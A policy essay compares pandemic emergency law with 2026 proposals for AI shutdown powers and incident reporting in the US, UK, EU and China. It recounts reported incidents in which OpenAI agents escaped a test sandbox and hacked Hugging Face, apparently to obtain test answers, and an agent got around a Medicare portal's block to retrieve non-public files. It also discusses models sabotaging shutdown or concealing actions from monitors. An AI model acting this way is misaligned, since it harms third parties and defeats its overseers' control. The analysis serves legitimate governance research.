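Hungary's government declared a new emergency when the old one was about to expire, Wisconsin's governor did the same until a court stopped him, and American health secretaries renewed their emergency every 90 days. In each case the expiry date limited the emergency only if a legislative majority or a court was willing to enforce it. Many countries set no date at all. More than a year into the pandemic, Kolvani and colleagues found numerous measures without a declared time limit, including some in Malawi, whose record was otherwise good.

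Other powers lapsed without dispute because the governments no longer much wanted them. Germany's automatic lockdown rules and Sweden's temporary law both ended on the dates set in statute. An expiry date is useful in that situation because an unwanted power could otherwise remain in law through neglect, but it is a weak defence against a government that wants to keep its powers and has the votes to extend them.

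Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend that every emergency have a fixed time limit and that any legislation passed under it expire when the emergency ends, unless parliament passes the legislation again in the ordinary way. Hungary already had much of the second rule, but in 2026 the new parliament turned emergency decrees into statute at its first sitting. The rule would work better if lawmakers had to reconsider a few decrees at a time, every few months.

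### Courts that ruled in time

Most of the judgments in the six countries came after the measure had ended, but several courts elsewhere ruled sooner. Lesotho's prime minister closed parliament in March 2020. The High Court held the closure illegal in April, and parliament resumed sitting. Kolvani and colleagues report that Lesotho's score for violations then fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Malawi's courts ruled against a national lockdown that had bypassed parliament, and they told lawmakers to write a new law. According to Arnhart, Kosovo's Constitutional Court required parliament's approval for decrees that restricted rights. Israel's ruling on location data and Wisconsin's on its stay-at-home order also came within weeks.

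In all these cases the judges decided who had the authority to act, which they could do without weighing evidence about the virus. That allows a quick ruling but does not guarantee one. Spain's court also ruled on procedure, and it took 16 months.

Fast court rulings are not enough if the government ignores them. Courts in El Salvador ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele for encouraging arbitrary detentions under the COVID-19 rules. He defied them, and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges involved.

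### Who reformed the law afterwards

The sharpest legal reaction came in the American states. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, argues that resistance to COVID-19 rules came partly from state statutes that gave governors virtually all emergency rule-making power. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls the legislatures' response a shortsighted overcorrection. The two arguments are compatible, since lawmakers left out of decisions for a year may well cut governors' powers too far when they respond.

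Excluding the legislature does not always produce a backlash, however. The British Parliament had little say over the lockdown rules and has left the urgent procedure unchanged. The difference is probably that a governor's opponents can control an American legislature, while British ministers normally command a majority in the Commons.

### What the comparison cannot show

None of this evidence can show which legal design saved the most lives, because countries also differed in how hard the virus hit them, in wealth and in public trust in the authorities. These differences probably mattered more than the wording of their laws. *The Pandemic and Constitutionalism* cites the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's view that state capacity, social trust and leadership explain the results better than whether a country is a democracy.

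Even the count of deaths is uncertain. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* found that by December 2020 more democratic countries had reported more deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.38, but 17 countries seemed to have reported no deaths. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* used excess mortality, which includes deaths that nobody recorded as COVID-19, and found that it was lower in more democratic countries. Violations of democratic standards did not correlate with reported deaths in 2020, but this is weak evidence because the reported counts are unreliable.

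The effects of trust are especially hard to separate from those of emergency law. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that democracies with high levels of trust were less likely to declare an emergency, though they suspected that this was entirely due to the Scandinavian countries. If trusting societies also cope better with epidemics, comparing countries will make emergency declarations look harmful even where they helped.

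Comparing one country before and after a change in its law avoids some of these problems. New Zealand had the same government and the same virus before and after May 2020, but the new law controlled ministers much more tightly. Three months later Auckland was under restrictions again, so the need for regular votes in the House did not stop ministers from acting. This is a single case, and ministers could count on a majority, but it is better evidence than the rankings that tighter control need not make a government slow.

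## Emergency powers over AI: laws and proposals

Most governments that locked down in 2020 used powers their legislatures had granted years earlier. They have far fewer such powers over AI. At the start of December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had a law written to let officials shut down an AI system in an emergency, although members of both legislatures had proposed one. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw an AI model, but only under ordinary product regulation. China relies on its general emergency law.

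### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Lieu cited the breach as a reason for urgency, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But the sponsors had drafted the bill before the disclosure, since the text on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July.

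The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, priced at American cloud rates. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would need to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would issue these rules within 90 days of enactment and revisit them every year. Its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would come 180 days after enactment, so companies would have to build the shutdown controls before they had official advice on how to do so.

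DHS could give a company orders after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside testing:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

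Any one of these is enough, so officials could act before anyone died. The fourth is very wide because it has no minimum level of harm. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but an AI office assistant that reorganized files its user wanted left alone would arguably qualify too.

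The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. An order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would have to verify.

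The secretary can issue an order only after an incident. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only as something DHS should consider when it writes the rules on what companies must be able to do. If a company's tests showed that a model it was about to release could disable a power grid, the secretary could not issue an order until an incident had occurred.

The bill's controls on the secretary are weak. An order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. The secretary must report to Congress on each order, but there is no deadline for the report, and Congress does not vote. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within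 60 days of the order, but the court would have no deadline to rule. The bill gives no right of appeal to the hospitals and businesses that depend on the system.

Companies that defy an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, 25 days of penalties would equal the minimum revenue that brings a company under the bill. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to DHS.

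It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, while the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers systems that companies offer to third parties. DHS could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill leaves "structured testing" undefined, and an unreleased model has no customers or revenue. As drafted, the power might not cover a company's most capable models in the months before release, when outsiders know least about them.

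On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair eight days earlier, wanted a vote before the Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If there is no vote, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but Democrats will control the House by then and Lieu will be one of their leaders.

Rival bills would give officials less power. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would require a shutdown mechanism but leave it mainly under developers' control, according to the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill of that name, and Tom Kean Jr introduced another in the House eight days later, ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports. The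 FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, deals with transparency, outside audits and incident reports. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order in September telling state agencies to study how to encourage or compel developers to build emergency stops.

### The British amendments

In Britain, the proposal came from backbench MPs, who tried to add it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill tightens the security duties of essential services and extends them to data centres. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled the clause with 11 supporters, including Conservatives and a Plaid Cymru member. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed it.

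UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre. The powers would not have existed until ministers made those regulations, which the clause did not require them to do.

The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer system, that an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale. Unlike the American bill, the clause lets ministers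 act on a likelihood of harm, and it covers AI systems that criminals use as weapons as well as those that act alone.

But the power can be used only if there is an existing compromise and the AI system is already available to many people in the country or to essential services. A model still in training would usually meet neither condition. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, the head of Control AI, said on X that the power would also help if the government thought someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The text does not support his claim.

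The best parts of NC12 concern preparation. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Ministers would report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies.

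Checks after an order would be quick but weak. The Secretary of State would have seven days to give Parliament the reasons and would have to try to arrange a debate in each House. The order would not need Parliament's approval, whereas regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. The clause sets no expiry date. If ministers closed premises or switched off systems to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirement or order compensation. That right does not clearly extend to the shutdown order itself, which an operator might have to challenge through ordinary judicial review.

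The Commons passed the bill on 16 June without NC12. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again in the House of Lords with what he called "a necessary emergency kill switch". Andy Burnham's government rejected the idea on 11 September. Its spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026).

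Ministers then tabled their own AI clause on 19 October, changing their position. In February a minister had argued that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give one source of risk undue priority, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause aims to understand how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details to follow in secondary legislation.

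Some critics thought the clause too broad and others too narrow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their models, and that it had received almost no parliamentary scrutiny. Miller, who works for a company that sells AI security, argued in *Cyber security* that it was too narrow. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, so it does not cover near misses, which are the earliest warning. He reports that when an MP asked for an example of what the clause would catch, the minister said he might have to write to her. Both complaints could be right, since the clause could cover too many companies and too few events, but they are hard to judge because ministers have left the details to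 secondary legislation.

Parliament had still not passed the bill on 30 November, when Burnham told MPs that AI tools appeared to have helped in a cyberattack on the benefits department. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI systems. The bill will require companies to report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that Sobel has also introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI.

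In November 2025, before either amendment, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed emergency powers for the government to obtain information from AI companies and restrict access to their models. Ministers have since moved some way towards the first power but refused anything like the second. Unlike NC12, a power over access could protect people in Britain from models that run on foreign servers, as most of the leading ones do.

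### Brussels, Beijing and the United Nations

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk", and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

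TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, contrasts this approach with a kill switch and correctly observes that Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers testing, security and incident reports, contains no red button. The power to withdraw a model is in Article 93. That power is poorly suited to a crisis because the Commission would normally evaluate a model before demanding that a company limit the risk, and may also hold a structured dialogue with the company first. The Act has no emergency declaration and no fast-track procedure that works within hours.

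Reporting is quicker than it would be under the American bill. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice turns this into deadlines that run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
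| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The American bill contains only the longest of these deadlines and would apply it even to an incident that killed ten people. The European deadlines, however, bind only developers that accept the code. Other developers must persuade the Commission by other means that they reported without undue delay.

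China has no statute written for AI emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, grades emergencies into four levels and lets governments close premises or restrict the use of equipment and facilities. In February 2025 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, the central government, issued a revised national emergency plan that includes AI among the risks to prepare for. The law and the plan give officials a ready basis for acting quickly against a Chinese company. The company would have little protection, because the law's terms are so general that a court would find few specific limits to enforce against officials.

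The table compares these laws with the two shutdown proposals.

| | Trigger | Decision-maker | Powers | Expiry | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US, in committee) | One of four kinds of incident, outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Slow, suspend or shut down a system | None | Report to Congress; company can petition within 48 hours or go to court within 60 days |
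| Amendment NC12 (UK, not adopted) | Reasonable belief that a compromise involving AI poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Shut down an AI system or a data centre | None, but restart only after a review | Report to Parliament within 7 days; High Court for enforcement action |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | European Commission | Require safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | EU courts |
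| Emergency Response Law (China, in force) | An emergency, graded in four levels | Government at the matching level | Close premises; restrict equipment and facilities | When the threat is under control | Mainly higher levels of government |

In all four rows, no legislature votes on whether an order continues. This is less surprising for the Commission's power, which is meant to be permanent and to cover one product at a time. It looks like an oversight in the American and British proposals, since both describe the power as an emergency or last-resort measure.

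On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel through which the two governments could discuss AI incidents. The channel gives no power over companies, but it could stop one side from mistaking a runaway system for a deliberate attack. No treaty obliges either government to use it, and each would have to admit a failure by one of its own companies to its main rival. In January 2020 China was late in answering WHO's questions about Wuhan, even though the IHR set a binding deadline.

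The legal scholar Jon Truby has proposed a broader arrangement, an emergency playbook for AI based at the United Nations, and cites the IHR as a precedent. A playbook would be easier to agree on than a treaty and would settle in advance whom governments should call. But the UN would depend more on states' goodwill than WHO does, because states have a legal duty to notify WHO.

### Whether shutdown would work

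Some specialists doubt that anyone can switch off AI. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks and that "you'd have to find all of it" first. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, compared switching off AI to shutting down the internet worldwide. The article also raises the possibility that an agent able to escape its limits could disable a kill switch.

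This is a good argument against a universal switch, but neither bill proposes one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop serving it, and the American bill targets such companies. The objection does hold for models whose weights anyone can download. Once thousands of people have copies, an order to the developer would not stop them from using the model, and most of them would fall below the American bill's revenue threshold. An order to a British data centre would not affect copies abroad either.

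A related complaint is that shutdown does more damage than the incident. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that work relying on a model could stop overnight. The American bill partly addresses this by allowing smaller steps, such as suspending one account. It also calls for DHS to consider slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. DHS must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. NC12 is much blunter, because its main power is shutdown and a data centre may also host customers unconnected to the AI system.

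Others say that such orders come too late. A TechRadar contributor argues that the breaches by AI agents in 2026 came from badly configured tests and unmonitored networks, and that no shutdown power would have prevented them. That is probably right, but shutdown is meant to limit an incident after it starts, so the speed of the order matters more. Under the American bill, DHS might not hear of an incident for 15 days, and it could not order anything until it had decided that one had occurred. A shorter reporting deadline would answer most of this objection.

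### The risk of abuse

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the American bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The bill is stricter than that, since the secretary must find that an incident has occurred and a court can review the finding. Still, a secretary who disliked a company could probably find some unintended behaviour in its products that fitted the fourth trigger. The company would have to obey until the secretary and the judges had decided its appeal. The bill also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. Setting a minimum level of harm for the fourth trigger and a fixed expiry date would remove much of the danger without delaying the first order.

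Leaving the switch with developers avoids abuse by officials, but, as Világgazdaság notes, companies would then be responsible for the final safeguard while competing to build the most powerful models. A company might hesitate to shut down its main product on weak evidence, especially if its rivals kept theirs running.

People outside the United States have a different fear, that an order to an American company could cut off users everywhere. The bill requires only that they be notified where practicable. Politico, citing Reuters, reported in July that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, after the White House abruptly restricted new models. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a survey by the software company Proton in which 74 per cent of respondents worried about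 losing access to services. Proton sells European alternatives to American services, so it stood to benefit from this result. But the worry is reasonable, because a foreign government could not vote on an American order or appeal against it.

### Whether existing law is enough

Officials already have some means of stopping an AI system. The White House restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 without a statute like Lieu's. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to let the government examine their models for hacking abilities up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Participation is voluntary. The Communications Act of 1934 also lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one.

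In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contains a separate power for ministers to give directions for national security. The Civil Contingencies Act might also apply. Ministers refused to use it in 2020 because the epidemic developed too slowly, but an AI system that suddenly disabled the power supply would be much closer to the "bolt from the blue" they thought the Act was meant for.

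These powers would be enough for some crises, but they have two weaknesses. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down the eviction ban partly because Congress had not clearly authorized it, and a president who used a 1934 statute against an AI company would invite the same challenge. Informal pressure avoids that problem only as long as companies comply, and it leaves no order for a court to review. Existing law also does nothing to prepare people to use these powers. British emergency regulations could require a data centre to isolate one AI system within the hour, but they could not supply the equipment or practice needed to do it.

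The burden of new law is harder to estimate. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. This suggests that regulation can slow access to new models, though companies may delay a release for other reasons. The figures are weak evidence of the effects of a shutdown power that officials might never use. The duties attached to that power, such as exercises and incident reports, would affect companies every year.

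## Which features of pandemic law would work for AI

The AI laws and bills of 2026 borrow some features of pandemic law, such as triggers and reporting deadlines, and omit others, such as votes on renewal. Which features are worth borrowing depends on how a crisis caused by AI would differ from an epidemic. Four differences matter most:

- Doctors and laboratories in many countries see the first cases of an epidemic. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and the first evidence of trouble is in their own records.
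- COVID-19 took weeks to spread from Wuhan to the rest of the world. OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in a matter of hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.
- Epidemics fade or settle at a level that officials can measure. If copies of a dangerous model spread, nobody could recall them all or be sure that the danger had passed.
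- Rival states usually all lose from an epidemic. A government that admitted its leading company had lost control of a model would also be telling its rivals what the model could do.

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, thinks American pandemic planning offers useful models for AI, especially regular drills and a White House office that settles which agency does what. But he says scientists understand germs much better than they understand frontier models, and he notes in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* that AI threats vary more than biological ones.

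The table gives a verdict on eight features of pandemic law.

| Feature | Verdict | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify within hours | Carries over if changed | Bind companies, and start the clock at the first serious alert |
| Agreed trigger | Carries over if changed | Cover near misses and testing as well as harm |
| Graded alarms | Carries over if changed | Use grades for slow trends, not to decide who hears about an incident |
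| Expert committee | Carries over if changed | Review orders after officials make them |
| Non-binding advice | Fails for developers | Keep it only between states |
| List of permitted measures | Carries over | Rehearse the measures with the companies |
| Expiry dates | Carries over if changed | End each order on a date, whether or not the danger has passed |
| Compulsory inquiry | Carries over | Report within months, with access to company records |

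### Two incidents on the IHR's timetable

The IHR require a state to be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and to notify WHO within another 24 if the event qualifies. Two AI incidents from 2026 show what effect the same deadlines would have had if the developer had been required to assess the incident and notify the victim.

On 8 July, agents that OpenAI was testing began to escape their isolated environment and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and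 told Hugging Face. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection publicly and called the incident "unprecedented".

The other incident began on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. An OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its request for some information. The agent got around the block and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

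| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI became aware | 19 July | By 12 August |
| Assessment due (48 hours) | 21 July | 14 August |
| Notice due (24 hours more) | 22 July | 15 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Result | 2 days early | At least 26 days late |

The table presents OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident too favourably, because the company had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity by agents in the test environment, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alert, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. Staff took the system offline and tightened some controls, but testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet.

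The IHR's deadline for notification runs from an urgent report, which usually arrives before anyone is sure of the cause. If it had run from the alert of 27 June, notice would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. If it had run from 5 July, notice would have been due on 8 July, three days before the intrusion. A regulator notified on either date might have asked OpenAI to keep its tests paused, though it would have had no reason to warn Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

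In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not notice the incident for up to 54 days. It found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face. A notification deadline would not have shortened that delay, because OpenAI did not yet know about the incident. The IHR separately require states to be able to detect outbreaks, a standard that most of them failed to meet. After recording the incident, OpenAI took another 29 days to report it.

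The Australian government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that ministers released to Parliament in November. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff read it the next afternoon, and on 15 September they confirmed the weakness, informed the national signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only on 19 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". He was right, but the notice then took nine days to reach his office, while the IHR allow three days for assessment and notification together.

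### Reporting within hours

A duty to report would probably work better against companies than it has against states. In January 2020, China answered WHO late, and WHO could do nothing about it. A government can fine a company under its jurisdiction, demand its records and prosecute executives who lie. Its power is weaker when the company is abroad, as Australia's position shows, but foreign companies usually have customers or offices in the country that they want to keep.

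A deadline of three days from the first serious alert looks achievable, since OpenAI needed only one day once it had made the connection. The first notice need not explain much. The IHR's system depends on early, incomplete reports that the state then updates. Companies might object that they would have to report every odd result from billions of runs, which is a reason to choose the trigger carefully. But the June and July alerts were not routine noise, since both had already led OpenAI's own staff to investigate.

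The duty also requires an office to receive the reports. The IHR oblige each state to run a focal point that WHO can reach at any hour, whereas the Medicare notice went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A single national office could also combine reports from different companies. Anyone who had received both OpenAI's alert of 5 July and Hugging Face's report of an attack by an autonomous agent might have connected them before OpenAI did. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of organizations, some of them governments, about misbehaviour by its models. When notices are sent separately, each victim sees only part of the evidence.

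Companies that report honestly may suffer for it, as South Africa did after reporting Omicron. KQED pointed out that other developers' silence did not prove their models had never escaped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models. States never agreed on compensation for countries that other governments punished for reporting, but a legislature could easily set much lower penalties for companies that report on time than for those caught later.

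### Triggers that include near misses

California already requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, under a law known as SB 53. O’Melveny, a law firm, lists what counts:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring

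The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and KQED reported that California's law expressly excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the AI Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

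The IHR's chart would have required notice of both incidents. Two of its four questions are whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread across borders, and a yes to any two requires notice. An AI agent that breaks into another organization's computers is unusual, and in both cases the effects crossed or could easily have crossed a border. The chart also covers risk, so it can require notice before anyone is hurt.

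Another reason this approach suits AI is that AI incidents often lack clear categories, as Mengesha (2026) observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A cyberattack might disable the safety controls of a biology laboratory, or a model might copy itself outside its developer's systems and then do nothing further. Any closed list of incidents would leave gaps, as the old IHR's list of diseases did when SARS appeared.

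People apply general criteria inconsistently, as WHO's Emergency Committees did. That matters little when the only result is a confidential report, but a government that can shut down a company needs stricter criteria. Canada's Emergencies Act had such criteria, which the judges could enforce. An AI law should therefore have broad criteria for reporting and strict ones for orders. Neither should exempt testing, since the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed happened while they were testing their models.

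### Grades of alarm

An intermediate level of alert might have helped WHO's Emergency Committee in January 2020, but graded alerts also give officials a reason to wait for the next level. Services Australia, which runs Medicare's systems, rated the portal incident as "low" impact. That was a reasonable judgement of the damage, since the files were mostly harmless, but it did not reflect the importance of the event. An AI agent had ignored a refusal and broken into a government server, the first incident of its kind in Australia. Grades based on damage will tend to understate early warnings, so they should not decide whether ministers or safety specialists hear about an incident.

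Grades are more useful for harms that build up over months. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose that panels of experts assign each type of AI incident to one of six phases, much as health agencies classify an epidemic:

1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated
4. Endemic and unmitigated
5. Endemic and mitigated
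6. Rare and mitigated

Each phase would have its own measures, from monitoring at the start to mandatory reports and audits later. The researchers tested the idea on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision and the miles driven. They compared those records with 75 incidents from a public database that relies largely on news reports. Statistical models could not identify the phase reliably from the news-based data, but experts who used the models as one source among several could reach a judgement. The researchers also applied the method to deepfake fraud, which uses realistic fake images, video or audio.

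News reports miss minor incidents, and other analysts might draw the boundaries between phases differently. A bigger obstacle to emergency use is the delay before incidents appear in the records, which averaged 170 days in the self-driving data. A panel working from such records could tell whether deepfake fraud was growing, but it would have learned of the attack on Hugging Face long after it was over.

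### Experts and advice

The government should be able to act before an expert committee meets. WHO lost a week in January 2020 while its committee was divided. In 2026, Director-General Tedros declared the Ebola emergency before he consulted a committee. An entire AI crisis might last less than a week, so AI law should also let the government declare an emergency first and consult experts afterward.

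Independent review soon after a crisis is still worth having, but reviewers' access to evidence would be a problem. Epidemiologists can usually get data from hospitals and laboratories in many places. With AI, the company under investigation may control both the evidence and the questions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI models, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began after both internal alerts and ended six days before OpenAI noticed anything. A statutory committee would need the right to choose its own questions and see the company's logs. Its members would also have to declare any work for AI companies, as WHO's committee members now declare conflicts of interest.

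Non-binding advice is the part of pandemic law that fits AI worst. It can achieve a lot in a pandemic because success depends on millions of people who have their own reasons to avoid infection. In England, voluntary measures may have started to reduce infections before the first lockdown. In an AI incident, the outcome may depend on one company, which would lose money by withdrawing its product and might expect its rivals to keep theirs running. Governments can order such a company to act, so they have no reason to rely on advice alone.

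States cannot give one another orders in this way. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose an international AI agency that would support common standards for testing and incident reports and give governments a trusted place to share information. The agency would not license models. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for a treaty. They argue that the central problem is private control of the technology, not rivalry between East and West, because every government is trying to oversee companies it knows little about.

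The Medicare case partly supports them. The United States and Australia are close allies, and the longest delays occurred inside the company. But the case is weak evidence about an incident involving American and Chinese systems, where each government might suspect an attack. WHO's experience suggests that an agency could publicize what it learned but could not make a reluctant government disclose anything. Rivals might still accept a narrower duty to tell each other about incidents that had already crossed a border, since the victim would often know anyway.

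### Permitted measures and the means to use them

A statute that names the measures officials may take would work for AI almost unchanged. Germany's parliament wrote its COVID-19 restrictions into law and they survived in court, whereas the US Supreme Court blocked measures that Congress had never clearly authorized. An AI law could list steps such as pausing a test, suspending certain users, withdrawing a model and preserving records. AI technology changes faster than quarantine methods, so the list should describe effects ("stop the system from acting outside the company") rather than technical methods that may soon be out of date.

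A government can have a legal power and still be unable to use it in time. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments should identify the abilities they would need in many different crises, rather than prepare only for the most likely one. They cite British planning for influenza, which failed to anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. They add that laws requiring companies to report incidents assume that whoever receives the reports can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage.

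Their pilot study, from August 2026, had a library of 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each ability, raters judged whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

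All but one of the abilities they rated generally needed preparation. Existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber scenarios, but loss-of-control scenarios were harder. Some of these required 12 of the 13 abilities at once, so a single gap could defeat the response. Coordination abilities ranked high under most of the strategies they considered. They therefore recommend that governments name a lead agency for each type of crisis now and check their contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators.

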